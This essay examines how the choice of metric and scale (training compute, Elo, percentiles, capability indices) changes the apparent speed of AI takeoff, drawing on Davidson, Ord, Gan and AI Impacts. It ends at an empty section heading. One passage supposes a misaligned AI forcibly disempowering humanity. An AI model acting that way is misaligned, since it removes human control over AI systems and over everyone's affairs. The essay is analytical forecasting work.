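# Choosing the capability metric by which AI takeoff is measured

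## What AI takeoff is and why its speed depends on what is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most of the debate about takeoff concerns its speed, because speed determines how much warning governments and developers would get and how long they would have to respond. People disagree about speed partly because they have different views of how AI research works, and partly because they compare estimates that measure different quantities and use different start and end points.

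A RAND report from early 2026 shows how far two such quantities can diverge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews published forecasts (language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it). It gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, of roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 and 37% for Google's later Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that AI's effects had not yet appeared in aggregate economic statistics. A plot of the exam scores would therefore show a more than fourfold rise, while a plot of wages or output would show little sign of AI. The two observations cover somewhat different periods, since the Danish labour-market study behind the economic claim stops in early 2024, before either model came out. This mismatch is fairly typical, because test scores tend to arrive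 with a new model, while economic data can trail it by a year or more.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: takeoff is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. Bostrom also offers an equation:

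rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Using the equation requires a unit of intelligence, but it doesn't define one. A commenter under the summary illustrated the problem with computers of different power. A machine that computes twice as many square roots in the same time could be called twice as smart, or it could be called smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If each doubling of power adds the same few days, steady doublings produce explosive growth on a chart of square roots and a straight line on a chart of forecast days.

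In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, starts measuring earlier than Bostrom. He measures the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He chose this period because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the approach to human level, when AI is still below human ability overall but already has huge effects. His model's median for this period is about three years. His best guess for Bostrom's period, from human-level AI to superintelligence, is less than one year.

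The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses those two milestones as the 0 and 1 of a capability index. The meaning of a value between them, such as 0.5, depends on the model used to fill in the middle. The three durations (three years, under one year and 1.5 years) do not contradict each other, because they run between different endpoints.

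### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Some definitions of takeoff speed don't measure AI's abilities. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

Davidson named the two families capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and surpasses human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows over that transition. The effect might be on output, employment, military power or technology, and each of these can change at a different speed.

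A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes how either can happen without the other. If AI races past human level while regulation and safety worries keep it out of most workplaces, and those barriers then give way over several decades, capabilities take off fast and impact slowly. If firms instead adopt advanced systems with much less delay than they adopted cruder ones, years of gradual improvement can affect the economy all at once. In the extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what people intended, forcibly disempowers humanity, so a chart of economic output would show no takeoff beforehand.

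*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's rough estimates of how long AI's ability and its deployment will each take to grow. If AI is aligned, he expects the share of tasks AI can do to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, and the share it is deployed to do to go from 20% to more than 95% in about ten. He says he is not confident of this. If AI is not aligned, he expects its impact to grow faster than its ability.

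One reason for delay is that thinking cannot replace physical inputs, such as the materials in a house. Going from 100 billion to a trillion AI systems, each able to do virtually any cognitive task, might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two. In one growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with fixed equipment and technology multiplies output by only about four. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a different reason in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that a brilliant system may, like a brilliant new graduate, still lack experience of the job. He thinks the lag between superintelligence and the competence of a senior professional could be six months to 20 years, depending on the occupation.

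Long lags have some historical support. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new motor. They conclude that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

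Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capabilities takeoff. He nevertheless trusts his capability forecasts more, because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus others about regulation, equipment and the labour of fitting AI into organizations. But capability metrics are harder to observe, and he concedes that some may be artefacts of a growth model. Economic measures have a serious drawback for safety, because economic signs of takeoff may appear only long after dangerous abilities exist.

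### The chain of quantities

The candidate metrics for the vertical axis form a causal chain. A developer buys chips and electricity and runs a training calculation of a certain size. This adjusts a language model until it predicts the next piece of text with less error. Models with lower error tend to score higher on tests and finish longer tasks unaided. That ability, multiplied by the number of copies running and their speed, gives the total amount of work. Some of that work is research, including research on AI, which feeds back to the start of the chain. Some of it becomes goods and services that people pay for. The chain ends with power, meaning what the owners of the systems, or the systems themselves, can make other people do.

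| Quantity | Usual unit | Has a maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | No, though chips, electricity and money limit it at any date |
| Prediction error | Average error per piece of text | It falls towards a floor |
| Test performance | Percentage of questions solved | Yes, 100% |
| Length of task | Hours of skilled human time, at a stated success rate | No |
| Total work done | Number of human workers who would add the same value | No |
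| Research output | Multiple of the progress humans would make without AI | No known one |
| Economic value | Dollars a year, or growth of output | No |
| Power over others | No agreed unit | Yes, if it means a share of all power |

The quantities near the top of the table are easy to count but only distantly related to the harms people fear. Sarma and colleagues say this ease makes thresholds based on training inputs attractive to policymakers. They also call such thresholds crude, because the amount of computing does not determine what a system can do and a legal threshold gives developers an incentive to game it. Quantities further down the table are closer to what matters but harder to measure.

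The last column matters because a forecast can depend on whether the metric has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The paper proves that on any metric with an upper limit, the gap between the two must eventually shrink to nothing, since both keep approaching that limit. On a metric without a limit, the gap can last forever or widen.

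Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code after every few hours' worth of work and cares about the share that is correct, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the first engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the biggest model, while the second will still want it. Fogelson and colleagues add that many metrics with a limit have a closely related metric without one. For instance, a percentage score can become a count of "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%), which has no upper limit. So whether a maximum exists depends on how the ability is measured as well as on the ability itself.

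### How to read the charts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed method of scoring. The frontier is the best system that exists on a given date. Anyone charting the frontier should state whether the chart includes unreleased models, because a new ability usually exists inside a company before anyone outside can use it. If the chart shows only released models, months of gradual internal progress can appear as a single step on the day of release.

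A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Davidson put the largest run as of July 2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a three followed by 24 zeros. Numbers of this kind are best plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples rather than for equal amounts, as they do on a linear axis. Each gridline might be ten times the one below it, a difference of one "order of magnitude".

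The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *g*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that the computing used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate it grows by a factor of four in a year and about a thousand in five years. On a linear axis, half of the five-year increase falls in the last six months, so the curve looks nearly flat at first and then very steep. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, because the doubling time is the same throughout.

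When a curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis, the doubling time itself is shrinking. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give median figures from his simulations. Ten years before AI can automate every cognitive task, the efficiency of AI software takes 2.9 years to double and the world economy takes 21.1. Two years before, the figures are 1.2 and 2.4. Over the same simulated years, then, software progress speeds up by a factor of a little over two and the economy by a factor of nearly nine. (The model assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, so a real economy would probably respond later.)

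AI progress can be fast without jumping. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than its neighbour a millimetre away. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year with no break in the curve. He uses the research group AI Impacts' definition of a jump, which is more than ten years of progress at the previous rate on one occasion.

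Under that definition, whether a model counts as a jump depends on the past trend of the metric used, so the same model can be a jump on one metric and routine on another. Suppose a new model raises the best score on two benchmarks by 25 points each. If the best score on the first had been rising by two points a year, the gain equals twelve and a half years of progress and counts as a jump. If the best score on the second had been rising by 20 points a year, the gain equals fifteen months of ordinary progress.

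### Three questions for any metric

The choice of metric and axis affects how steady progress looks on a graph. Training computation that doubles at regular intervals looks explosive on a linear axis and straight on a logarithmic one, and a percentage score has to flatten near 100% however quickly the systems improve. A bend in a curve is therefore evidence about AI only once the reader knows how the curve would have looked if progress had stayed steady.

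Capability metrics behave differently near human level. A FLOP count passes through that region with nothing to mark it. Davidson's percentage of automatable tasks stops there because it cannot exceed 100% of the tasks that humans do, so it cannot measure the progress beyond human level that Bostrom's definition is about. Davidson's companion measure, the number of human-level systems the world's computers could run, continues past that point, and he suggests ten billion as an endpoint.

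Speed matters to Davidson because a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time for safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A metric that moves independently of danger is a poor guide to either interval. Fogelson and colleagues describe a test that records how often a model misbehaves. Expected harm is that rate multiplied by the harm from each instance, which may grow as models become more capable. To illustrate, if the rate halves every year while the harm per instance triples, expected harm rises by 50% each year even though the test results keep improving. Measures of useful work have a similar weakness. Davidson points out that AI which multiplies humanity's cognitive output tenfold may be much less risky if it makes no plans of its own and has no awareness of people or of the levers of power.

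## How a change of scale changes the shape of a progress curve

Two people can agree on how to rank all AI systems and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up, because a ranking doesn't specify how far apart the systems are. The shape of a progress curve depends on those distances. Rescaling a metric means replacing it with another that ranks all systems in the same order but spaces them differently.

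### Order, distance and ratio

Measurement theory classifies scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner could lead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention, so ratios are not meaningful. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the apparent doubling disappears when the temperatures are converted to 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms in any unit.

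Many claims about the pace of AI assume a ratio scale without saying so. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a doubling time of seven months, concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", and extrapolates to AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. A quantity that doubles every seven months does grow about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)), but calling it "capability" assumes that its ratios are ratios of capability. The square of that quantity would rank every system identically, yet it would grow more than tenfold a year and 25-million-fold by 2030. The base-2 logarithm of the original quantity would also keep the ranking, but it would rise steadily by about 1.7 a year, or about 12 in total.

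Moving the zero of a capability metric can change the apparent shape of its growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) holds that multiplying a metric by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, preserves all qualitative statements about growth. This is right about the very long run but can mislead over a short stretch. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 grows by 100% at every step. Adding ten to each number gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which grows by 9%, then 17%, then 29%, so a steady exponential now appears to have a rising growth rate. The paper deals with this by fixing one "canonical" zero and unit. However, one could also fix a zero and a unit for the logarithm of the same metric, so this kind of convention can't decide between the metric and its logarithm.

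### One history, three curves

Suppose a system's capability on some metric is A = e^t, where t is time. We can rescale A as B = ln A or as C = A/(1 + A).

| Time t | A = e^t | B = ln A | C = A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.14 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 4 | 0.98 |

*A* is exponential, *B* is a straight line and *C* is an S-curve, but all three can accurately describe the same progress. If *A* is the odds that the system succeeds at some task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), then *B* is the log-odds (the logarithm of *A*) and *C* is the probability of success. Between times 2 and 4, *A* rises by 47 and *C* rises by 0.1. An analyst using *A* could therefore report explosive growth while another using *C* reports diminishing returns for the same system over the same period.

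Calculus shows what is going on. If B = h(A) for some increasing function h, then

dB/dt = h′(A) × dA/dt

d²B/dt² = h′(A) × d²A/dt² + h″(A) × (dA/dt)²

Since h′ is positive, a rise on one scale is a rise on the other, but acceleration may not carry over. The last term depends on how h curves, and if h curves downwards sharply enough, that term cancels or outweighs the acceleration in *A*.

### Chess ratings

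Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess as his main example of the problem. Chess is a good example because its scores have an exact meaning. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 has odds of three to one against a player of strength 1, which is a 75% chance of winning. Chess's Elo ratings are the logarithms of these strengths, apart from some arbitrary constants. Conventionally, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

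As an illustration, take a chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year and starts level with an opponent that never improves. Ignoring draws:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Strength relative to opponent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The columns again show the straight line, the exponential and the upper half of the S-curve. Ord complains that papers sometimes contrast chess with other domains by claiming that chess AI improves only linearly. It has improved roughly linearly in Elo, but he notes that papers could equally report exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed player.

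Elo is an interval scale. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding a constant to every rating doesn't affect any prediction. A program can play perfectly on the small boards the paper studies, so the paper sets perfect play at zero and gives every weaker player a negative rating. Ratings in those games therefore can't go above zero, although the Elo formula itself has no upper limit.

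Elo differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale only if odds multiply along a chain of players. If Ann beats Bob with odds of three to one, and Bob beats Cy with odds of four to one, Ann should beat Cy with odds of twelve to one. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that this can fail even when the players have a clear order, and that Elo may then get the order wrong. To put numbers on their example, suppose Ann beats each of the others 55% of the time and Bob beats Cy 95% of the time. Ann ranks first because she is favored against both opponents. But Elo ratings have to reproduce each player's total score. Bob averages 1.40 points from one game against each opponent and Ann averages 1.10, so Bob gets the higher rating. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, which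 predicts results in real games significantly better than Elo does.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that the Bradley-Terry model poorly fits matches among about 200 chess programs. It also notes that in most real datasets, the majority of pairs never play each other. A very old chess program would almost never beat a current one, so a chart of progress over several decades depends on long chains of comparisons. Small errors at each link can add up to a large error in the total rating difference.

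### Growth that reaches infinity

Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The familiar one is that nobody agrees on what it is. The less familiar one is that even people who agreed on a complete ranking of AI systems would still have to decide which numbers to give them. He asks how much this matters for models of AI that improves itself, in which the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

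dA/dt = f(A)

If the rate f(A) at which *A* increases is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A eventually exceeds every constant, so that *A* overtakes every exponential curve. Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If f(A) = A ln A, then *A* grows as an exponential of an exponential, but ln A grows exponentially and ln(ln A) grows linearly.

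A more extreme kind of growth reaches infinity by a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, *A* becomes infinite at time T (a singularity). The integral equals 1/A₀ for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A, the integral diverges, so *A* is finite at every date.

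Rescaling does not change this integral, provided that both measures go to infinity together. If *B* = h(*A*), a small step in *B* is h′(*A*) times as large as the step in *A*, but the speed in *B* is also h′(*A*) times as large, so the step takes the same time. Ord calls two measures *similar* if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too, as with a measure and its logarithm.

| f(A) | *A* over time | ln A over time | Infinite by a finite date? |
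|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | Straight line | No |
| A ln A | Exponential of an exponential | Exponential | No |
| A² | 1/(T − t) | −ln(T − t) | Yes, at T on both scales |

The middle row is easy to miss because many economic models allow only powers, f(A) = kA^r, and under that formula all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. In Ord's example, monthly growth rates are 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, *A* would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although someone using the power formula might mistake it for the approach to a singularity.

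Singularities survive rescaling, but no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of f. Whether one occurs depends on the integral over every level up to infinity, and faster growth over one range can offset slow growth over another. Ord treats returns measured over a limited range as weak evidence, and expects something to stop any real process before T.

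Ord puts more weight on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. When improvement comes in separate rounds, a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Capability must also grow without bound, but the gain per round needn't increase. Generation time is a duration, so it doesn't depend on the capability scale, whereas doubling time does because it also depends on the size of the gain per round. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

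The result about similar measures doesn't cover a pair in which one goes to infinity and the other stays finite. Ord's example compares mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, with the percentage of tasks a system gets right. If a system fails on 10% of its tasks today and that rate falls by one percentage point a year, its reliability climbs evenly from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 today to 20 after five years, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten years it is infinite, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

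Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, though it took decades to establish this, but no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre. Ord thinks an infinite mean time between failures is like the infinity at the event horizon, and he regards the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, as roughly the same kind of measure. More generally, a narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one barely moves, and the date of the singularity is then just the date on which AI effectively solves the narrow problem.

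### A takeoff model on three scales

Infinities are a remote concern for most forecasts, but the choice of scale also affects models that stay finite. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. His capability index F is 0 when AI automates machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed the index rises according to

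dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

where θ is a constant that makes the journey last 18 months. The factor 10^F says that AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as AI at the start, given the same compute. Research compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. The two effects together make F rise 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. It passes one half at about month 15, and the second half takes about three months.

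The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, solves this equation exactly. With t in months, the solution is

F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1)/(2^1.5 − 1)]

Now consider a different index, G = (1 − 10^(−F))/0.9. This is an illustration, and Gan does not propose it as a measure of capability. G also runs from 0 to 1 and rises whenever F does. Substituting the solution for F gives a simpler path:

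G = (2^(t/12) − 1)/(2^1.5 − 1)

The factor 10^F cancels out. G rises only 2.8 times as fast at the end as at the start, entirely because compute grows, and it passes one half at about month 11. A third option is 10^F itself, the speed of research at fixed compute.

| Month | F | G | Research speed, 10^F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
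| 18 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Halfway point | Month 15.1 | Month 11.2 | Month 17.0 |

After a year, the takeoff is 29% complete on F and 55% complete on G. Every system in the model has the same abilities on the same dates in both cases. Better AI still speeds up research under G, but G puts the upper levels closer together, which exactly offsets the speed-up.

The choice of scale affects a model's conclusions when the modeller states an assumption in terms of that scale. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard, the total risk of catastrophe built up over the takeoff, falls in the second half of F, which covers the last three months. Translating the finished model into G would leave those dates unchanged. But a modeller who began with G and assigned three quarters of the hazard to its second half would spread that hazard over nearly seven months. A government would then have more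 than twice as long to act during the most dangerous phase, even though the two assumptions are worded the same way.

### Which claims survive

The table sorts common claims about progress by what they require of the scale.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| System X is better than system Y | An order |
| A rival reached level X eight months after the leader | An order and a calendar |
| Progress sped up, this step was bigger than the last, or takeoff is half over | Meaningful differences |
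| Capability doubled, or grows 20% a year | Meaningful ratios |
| Capability would become infinite by a finite date | Any one of a set of similar measures |

A developer's lead illustrates the difference between the second row and the third. Gan distinguishes the capability gap, the difference between two values of F, from the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Suppose two developers move along his full-speed path six months apart. When the leader is at month 6, the gap is 0.10 on F and 0.23 on G. When the leader finishes at month 18, the gap is 0.71 on F and 0.45 on G. The gap has grown about sevenfold on F and about doubled on G, while the calendar lag is still six months.

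A lead in months can still mislead, because a follower's calendar lag can differ from the time it would need to catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts, because much of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both sides then pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumed work would need only 5.7 months to catch up. A government can use the calendar lag to measure how far ahead it is, but it needs the catch-up time to judge how long it could stop without losing its lead.

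The definition of a jump as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate also depends on the scale. Suppose the chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year suddenly gains 400. In Elo that is eight years of progress, so it isn't a jump. But the program is now ten times as strong, so it has added nine times the strength it had just before the gain. The previous year added only about a quarter of that strength, so at that rate the gain would take about 36 years and counts as a jump. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by extending the whole fitted curve instead of its latest slope, because the straight line in Elo and the exponential in strength both reach the new level after eight years.

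### Are some scales more natural?

One could object, with some justification, that many of these rescalings are tricks, since nobody would measure temperature by its exponential. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, an Elo difference of 100 points predicts the same odds anywhere on the scale, and stretching the ratings arbitrarily would destroy that property. Some statistical models that combine many benchmarks into one number rely on a similar log-odds structure.

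Strength is just as natural a scale as Elo. Equal ratios of strength predict equal odds, so the two scales carry the same information about match results, but progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in strength. Match results rule out most scales but not either of these two. The takeoff model also has several natural scales. F is the logarithm of research speed at fixed compute, and 10^F is the speed itself. G is proportional to the accumulated research capacity needed to reach a given level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses G in its analysis of slowdowns, because a fixed cut in the share of compute going to research delays every milestone by the same factor on that scale. Each scale suits a particular question, and their halfway points are almost six months apart.

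A practical purpose can sometimes settle which measure to use. Someone who wants to leave a system running unattended over a weekend should care about the time between failures. A firm that pays a fixed amount for each mistake should look at the percentage of tasks that go wrong, because its costs are proportional to that percentage. General intelligence has no single use, and Ord leaves open whether there is any fact about which measure of it is natural.

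Takeoff forecasts avoid part of the problem when they give the time between named levels. Davidson estimates about three years for the approach to human level and under a year from there to superintelligence, and these estimates mean the same thing on any scale that keeps systems in the same order. Whether progress is faster in the second, shorter period also depends on how much capability increases in each period, which can't be determined from a ranking of systems.

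## Where human level falls on different scales

Forecasts of takeoff start or end at human level, but people differ a lot in ability, so human level covers a range on any capability scale. The wider the range, the longer AI takes to cross it at a given speed. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, explains that this width determines how long people have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that could threaten human existence.

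### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that human intelligence spans a narrow range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, with a longer one. On the longer scale, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky measures distance by brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks they differ by a few genetic tweaks at most, while a chimp's brain is much further from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected when he saw the diagram in 2006 that Einstein should be far off to the right.

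Bostrom added timing to this picture in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach a mouse's intelligence, many more to reach a chimp's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. He then expects it to pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". Even if AI moves along the line at a steady speed, it crosses the human part quickly because that part is short, and people used to comparing humans with each other perceive a leap.

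AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this argument, which would imply that AI would never spend years being employable but not good enough to promote. The weak point is the inference that because human brains are similar, it takes little effort to get from a worse one to a better one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* examines this inference in detail. Every generation of humans acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brain. A machine often gets worse when a random part breaks but rarely gets better when a random part is added. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain can have nearly the same architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody infers that it is easy to get from the first to the second.

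AI Impacts also points to large differences in performance. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Such ratios don't settle the matter either, because training and non-cognitive skills contribute to them. The size of a difference in intelligence also depends on the scale used. The same scientists could differ slightly in intelligence on one scale, with an enormous effect on their output, and enormously on another, with a proportionate effect.

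Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarizes Yudkowsky's position as applying to any objective measure, including neuron counts, evolutionary work and performance on tasks. Task performance is the easiest of these to check against the history of AI, because we can look up how long machines took to progress from weak human play to the best human play.

### How long machines took to cross the range

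Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) defines the range as running from 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, to 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. A program rated about 800 existed in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the range, gaining an average of 43 points a year. The best engine's rating had reached 3558 by July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The Elo chart therefore has no obvious bend where machines pass the best humans, although the 1957 figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

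The table gives the results for chess and five other tasks. The last column compares each result with Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI should take much longer to reach the human range than to cross it.

| Task | Range used | First attempt to bottom of range | Bottom to top | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to highest human rating | About 0 years | About 49 years | Grace |
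| English draughts | Beginner to world champion | Under 10 years | About 38 years | Grace |
| Go | Beginner to top-ranked player | Under 19 years | Over 30 years | Grace |
| StarCraft | New player to strong professional | About 0 years | About 21 years | Grace |
| ImageNet (naming what is in photographs) | Untrained person to trained annotator | Over 14 years | 3 years | Yudkowsky |
| Diabetic retinopathy (detecting eye disease in images) | Just below expert to expert | Not applicable | 10 to 20 years | Grace, weakly |

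Some of the dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) takes 2017 as the end of the crossing. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, which is too short to establish who is stronger. A later version then beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the odds of winning multiply from one matchup to the next, the later version was better than Ke Jie provided the May version could have beaten him in more than 11% of games. The draughts date is less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook took the title in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

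The only fast crossing, in image classification, is also the one with the least human data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) tested five people on the task, in which a player makes five guesses per photograph and succeeds if any of them is right. Their median score was 81%, an error rate of 19%. The top of the range is the better of two trained annotators, who made errors on 5.1% of images. The best program in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2%. The leading programs reduced this to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, so they passed both the human median and the better annotator within three years. Nobody competes seriously at labelling photographs, so the true top of the human range might be much higher.

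Most of the slow crossings are in games, which AI Impacts acknowledges as a limitation. Skill at games also depends on both talent and training. Yudkowsky compares brains, but a Go champion differs from a beginner largely because of years of practice. If everyone trained equally hard, the human range would be narrower and a machine would cross it in less time. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason. Calendar years are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a year of work by hobbyists counts the same as a year of work at a large company.

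Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "few moments". In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, though he put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Some readers replied that he had conceded more than he needed to, because they took the diagram to be about how much room there is above Einstein, which the crossing times provide little evidence about.

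### The share of humans outperformed

A common way to place AI relative to people is to give a percentile, the share of humans it outperforms. This metric can produce a leap from perfectly steady progress. As an illustration, suppose human ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 Elo points, and machines gain 50 points a year. Then

share outperformed = Φ((machine's rating − average human rating) / 300)

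where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Years from average human level | Rating relative to average | Humans outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| −18 | −900 | 0.1% |
| −12 | −600 | 2% |
| −6 | −300 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | +300 | 84% |
| 12 | +600 | 98% |
| 18 | +900 | 99.9% |

The machine's rating rises in a straight line, while the percentage of people it has overtaken follows an S-curve. Near the human average, it overtakes almost 7% of humanity each year. Twelve years earlier it was overtaking less than 1% a year, because few people have ratings that low. The S-curve comes from how human ratings are distributed, so its steep part isn't evidence that AI research has sped up.

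The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile spans 2.56 standard deviations, or about 770 points. Crossing it takes about 15 years at 50 points a year and about 18 months at 500 points a year. Warning time depends on the width of the human range divided by the speed of progress, so even a wide range gives little warning if progress becomes fast enough. AI Impacts makes the related point that if AI improves itself, past crossing times would be a poor guide, although the size of the human range relative to the space below it would still be informative.

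Percentiles also compress differences at the top of the range. AI Impacts quotes 1500 as the rating of an average chess player and 2200 as professional level. With a standard deviation of 300, a program rated 2200 outperforms 99% of players but is still 682 points below the human record. Closing that gap at 50 points a year would take nearly 14 years, and the program would be within the top 1% of players the whole time. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* claims that the median practitioner of a skill is often closer to a beginner than to the best. This is true of chess, where the average player is 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below the record.

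The percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. Counting people who have never learned chess would raise every program's percentile without changing any program.

### Why there is no single crossing date

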